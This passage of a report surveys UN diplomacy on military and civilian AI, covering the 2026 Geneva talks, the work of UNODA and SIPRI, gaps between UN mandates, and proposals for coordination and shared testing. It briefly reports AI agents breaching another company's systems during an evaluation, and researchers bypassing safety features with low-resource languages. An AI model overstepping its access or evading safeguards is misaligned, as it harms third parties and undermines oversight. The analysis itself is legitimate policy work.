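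### Three days in Geneva

The talks took place on 15–17 June 2026, with thirteen sessions on subjects including definitions, nuclear and biological weapons, cyber operations and the gap between advanced militaries and other states. The United States did not attend. Joris and colleagues add that Israel and most of the large technology companies in the field took no active part, so some of the main users and suppliers of military AI were missing from the discussion.

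Participants considered measures ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Klare reports that Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Most agreed that talks should continue, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join. Supporters suggested giving it specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. China supported a new UN process. Russia said it could accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the major powers. The second condition would let the United States block the dialogue by staying away.

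Joris and colleagues criticised the talks for treating military AI as a separate domain. Armies often use general-purpose models and other commercial technology, and their suppliers also sell to civilian customers. States have already accepted principles of transparency, accountability and oversight for civilian AI. Joris and colleagues would start from those principles and add special rules only where military use requires them. They also thought delegates paid too little attention to companies and the personal data from mass surveillance that goes into some military systems.

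Their argument is strongest on companies, because a rule addressed only to armed forces may come too late to change how a supplier builds its product. But there is still a political reason to keep civilian and military AI governance apart. Several governments object to applying human rights law to military AI, and bringing in civilian governance principles would make that dispute harder to avoid.

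The next decision fell to the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. The First Committee met in October, a month before the CCW Review Conference, so states had to consider a new process on military AI without knowing whether the expert talks on autonomous weapons would continue. That month, 163 states backed another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Review Conference then extended the expert talks to 2028, so any working group created before then would have to run alongside them.

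### What UNODA and SIPRI do in this diplomacy

UNODA supports these talks but has no vote in them. Resolution 80/58 required it to help convene the June meeting and give the First Committee a written factual summary, but it could not choose among the proposals or commit states to any of them. The First Committee's secretary put the cost of the meeting at about $78,000, including $9,500 for two UNODA staff to travel to Geneva.

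Joris and colleagues link the focus on weapons and humanitarian law to UNODA's role in convening the meeting and to the choice of invited speakers, most of whom specialised in that law. Side events, where the UN human rights office and civil society groups took part, covered a wider range of issues. Russia's delegate had asked in advance how states would approve the final report, so even a factual summary can be disputed.

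SIPRI takes part as a research institute. Its work on military AI is linked to the project on civilian AI mainly through people who have worked on both. Boulanin and Palayer, who wrote the project's closing report with Ovink, also co-wrote the yearbook chapter on the CCW and General Assembly talks. Boulanin and Ovink also gave evidence to the House of Lords committee that examined AI in weapon systems in 2023. These connections made it easy to share knowledge between the two subjects, but they did not give the project a role in the negotiations.

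SIPRI's recent military work has moved towards the companies that supply armed forces. After its February 2026 report on military procurement, SIPRI organised a side event with Germany at the First Committee that October. States, international organisations and civil society groups discussed how the military AI industry could help ensure compliance with humanitarian law. Chris King, who heads UNODA's branch on weapons of mass destruction, joined the panel at another side event that month, on AI and nuclear escalation (SIPRI 2026).

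The sponsors of the UN resolutions have given other explanations for their text. The Dutch delegate said that feedback from states had shaped the 2025 version and welcomed the Secretary-General's report. Resolution 79/239 acknowledges the contribution of UN bodies, academia and civil society in general terms but does not mention the project.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body separate from UNODA, has since begun work closer to the project's method. In October 2026 it announced a forum on military AI and a plan for voluntary guidelines on responsible behaviour by industry, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, argued that companies' design and development decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within the law. UNODA and SIPRI had made a similar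 argument to civilian developers, but UNIDIR is consulting defence technology companies, subcontractors and investors, who already know they are working for armed forces. Geiss said the centre running the forum had received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, which had refused to attend the June talks.

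## Who at the UN deals with the dangers of civilian AI?

No single UN body deals with the dangers of civilian AI. The UN discusses civilian and military AI separately, and neither discussion may cover a civilian product that someone turns into a weapon. UNODA and SIPRI used part of their project to raise this problem with diplomats, and the project's closing report proposed ways for international organisations to address it.

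### Two sets of mandates

The UN's current work on civilian AI stems from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted with the wider Pact for the Future in September 2024. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the negotiators largely left out how people could turn civilian AI into weapons, because military uses were outside the Compact's scope.

The Compact led to two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss those findings and share experience. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the terms for both without a vote in resolution 79/325, which limits them to "the non-military domain". Leaving out military AI may have made agreement easier.

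Neither body can regulate, because the Panel will not make rules or enforce standards and the Dialogue is a place for discussion (UN News, 2026). A UN (2026) notice lists the four offices that support the Dialogue, and UNODA is not one of them. The four are the Secretary-General's office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and UNESCO.

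In UN disarmament work, the CCW experts discuss autonomous weapons, and the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI excludes civilian AI. Bruun and colleagues call this a "clear separation" between military and civilian AI. The separation is less strict in the Security Council, which held meetings on AI and peace in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At the 2025 debate, states discussed both misuse and the loss of human control. South Korea, which convened the debate, was not seeking any decisions.

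Some UN recommendations extend beyond military AI. UN document A/80/237 recommends governing AI in "military and other security domains" at every stage, starting with design. Whether those other domains include a civilian developer's work is open to interpretation.

### One drone, several mandates

Suppose a company writes tracking software for farm drones, and an armed group later uses it to follow and attack vehicles. The software is clearly a civilian matter while the company is designing it. The Panel can assess the evidence on such products, and governments can use the Dialogue to discuss what developers should check before release, but neither body can require the company to do anything.

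If a national army arms the drone, states can raise the matter in the General Assembly's talks on military AI, although the company's original work is still outside the resolution. An attack by an armed group is harder to address because it has a military purpose in the ordinary sense, so the Panel might consider it outside its mandate, and talks about how states' armed forces use AI would have little influence on the group.

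The CCW experts could take up the case if the drone chose and attacked its targets by itself, but not if a fighter watched the video and picked each vehicle, even if the software handled most of the operation.

Other kinds of misuse would go to different forums:

| What someone does | Where states could discuss it | What that forum leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Develops tracking software for farming | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Binding rules for the developer |
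| Arms the drone for a national army | General Assembly talks on military AI | The original civilian design |
| Lets the drone select and attack targets | CCW expert group | Drones whose targets a human selects |
| Uses a language model in a cyberattack | The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT Security | Misuse unrelated to cyber security |
| Uses a model to design a toxic chemical | Meetings under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Misuse unrelated to chemical weapons |

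States therefore have somewhere to discuss most of these harms, but no UN body has the authority to ask what the developer should have done before releasing the product.

The most detailed international guidance for developers comes from outside the UN. Under the Group of Seven's voluntary code of conduct, companies should assess risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, including cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. Both codes are about advanced AI systems, so probably neither would cover a small company's drone software.

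### Taking the subject to diplomats

On 18 October 2024 UNODA, SIPRI and the EU held a First Committee side event on the misuse of civilian AI. UNODA counted more than 60 participants from universities, civil society, industry and international organisations. Marketa Homolkova, from the EU's delegation in Geneva, said that arms control had to adapt to new technology and noted the growing threat of AI misuse in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Radha Day of UNODA said that dealing with AI would take both expertise and cooperation among states.

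Charles Ovink then asked four speakers how civilian AI affects peace, how existing governance addresses those effects and how to connect the separate parts of that governance. Boulanin pointed to new laws in the EU and California. He also considered the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI critical for overseeing the effects of civilian AI, including on peace.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, spoke for industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the association in 2023. He said companies were prepared to act responsibly, and presented their recent cooperation with the US government as a sign that they accepted the need for regulatory limits. Three months later, a new US administration revoked the executive order that had encouraged such cooperation.

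Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, said that developers and policymakers share responsibility for education about AI, and called for a conversation across sectors to establish common values. Kerstin Vignard, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, criticised the idea that innovation is inherently fragile or beneficial and argued for strong regulatory standards. She added that many researchers do not know that people working on governance want to cooperate with them. The event ended with a call for further dialogue. UNODA's summary mentions no government proposals.

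The New York meetings of May 2025 brought in more senior officials. On 7 May, delegates from member states joined AI researchers for a tour of a robotics laboratory at New York University and a panel on preventing misuse. The two-day workshop that followed included a discussion with Maritza Chan Valverde, who chaired the First Committee, Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and Adedeji Ebo, UNODA's director. UNODA does not report what they said, but the discussion included both sides of the division, since Gill's office works on the civilian side and the First Committee on the military side.

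That July the project was also represented at AI for Good, the ITU's annual summit in Geneva. Ovink, Jules Palayer of SIPRI and Vivianne Manlai of the Talos Network told an audience of more than 200 that change had to start with educating AI practitioners.

### Four proposals and what followed

In their November 2025 report, Boulanin and colleagues argued that international organisations could do much without a new treaty or agency. They found that the ITU, ODET, UNESCO and UNODA each handle part of the subject, but none can coordinate all of it. Governments have a similar problem. An economy ministry may promote responsible AI while a cyber security agency deals with attacks and the foreign ministry covers weapons of mass destruction. Better coordination at the UN would help less if diplomats still received instructions from only one of these offices.

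The first proposal was for the Scientific Panel to make AI's impact on peace and security a standing item on its agenda. The *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 2026) did cover several kinds of misuse, particularly cyberattacks. It describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine. Finding such a flaw can help defenders repair it or attackers exploit it. The Panel also warns that advanced models might help private actors develop biological weapons.

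However, the Panel leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons, as its mandate requires. It also excludes malicious uses of chemical and biological technology in the military domain. The Panel could thus study how a criminal might use a model to learn to make a toxin, but probably not how a state weapons programme might do so.

The Panel plans further briefs on an open-ended list of subjects that includes the environment and child safety but does not mention peace and security. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the Panel's first brief, which was about AI agents that breached another company's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them. The Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, although the incident involved a loss of control, not misuse. The Panel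 has thus addressed peace and security in response to particular incidents, whereas a standing item would have it do so regularly.

IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports that the Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue's terms include safe and secure AI and human oversight, so delegates can raise misuse by criminals or other private actors. The Dialogue's mandate also excludes military use.

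Boulanin and colleagues also proposed a joint working group to coordinate work on AI under the treaties on chemical, biological, conventional and nuclear weapons. One general-purpose model might be relevant to several of these treaties, and experts on one kind of weapon may not know what experts on another have learned about it. The treaty bodies have material to share, such as the March 2026 final report of the working group on AI at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW (2026)).

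For cyber security, they suggested that the General Assembly ask UNODA to support discussions of AI in the thematic groups of the Global Mechanism on ICT Security. This is perhaps the easiest of the four to justify, because AI is already changing how people find and exploit software flaws. It is unclear whether states have acted on this idea or on the joint working group.

The last proposal was for the ITU to help countries pool resources for testing AI systems. Some tests would need outside specialists, because knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological risks is spread across several organisations, including UNODA and the International Atomic Energy Agency. At the launch of the Panel's report, Guterres promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI (UN 2026). That promise is broader than shared testing and does not commit the ITU to organising such testing.

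### Should the UN do more?

The United States opposes even the limited role the UN has now. It stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to AP (2026). Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the US mission, objected that the UN had neither the mandate nor the expertise for such a body. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the selection of members as opaque. Guterres said the ITU, ODET and UNESCO had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

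Lovelace's argument about authority would apply better to a future UN regulator than to the Panel, which can only publish assessments. The concern about influence is more reasonable, because governments approve the members and will use their findings in policy debates. The members serve in a personal capacity, though, and include two Americans and two Chinese.

Large AI companies have a more practical objection. They think the UN would be too slow, although they accept that international coordination could close loopholes. Scholars and civil society groups told Boulanin and colleagues that the companies also want to avoid the cost of complying with international rules.

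The doubt about speed has some support. About 21 months passed between the adoption of the Compact and the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled three to five times while the UN set up the Panel and waited for its first findings. The Panel has been quicker since then, and its September brief covered an incident from that summer, but negotiating rules among almost 200 governments would take much longer.

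Supporters of a larger UN role reply that national rules leave gaps between countries and depend on each government being able to enforce them. The Panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States also has about 75 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. A government that lacks both the expertise and the computing power may have to rely on what a foreign company reports about its own product.

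The Panel also considers the Global South more exposed to AI's security risks, partly because it depends on foreign software and has fewer resources to recover from an attack. Boulanin and colleagues add that models have little training data in languages such as Zulu, and that researchers have used such languages to get around safety features. They also describe how mining for AI hardware damages ecosystems and workers' health. The AI practitioners they consulted from countries outside the main centres of AI development were more supportive of international governance, and many saw it as the only way to correct such imbalances.

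These replies make a better case for shared testing and information than for a UN regulator. But even shared testing would depend on the companies. The Panel notes that developers let only selected organisations use some of the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. An ITU testing programme could examine models that anyone can use, but it would need the developers' permission to test the restricted ones. Almost all the leading developers are in the United States or China.
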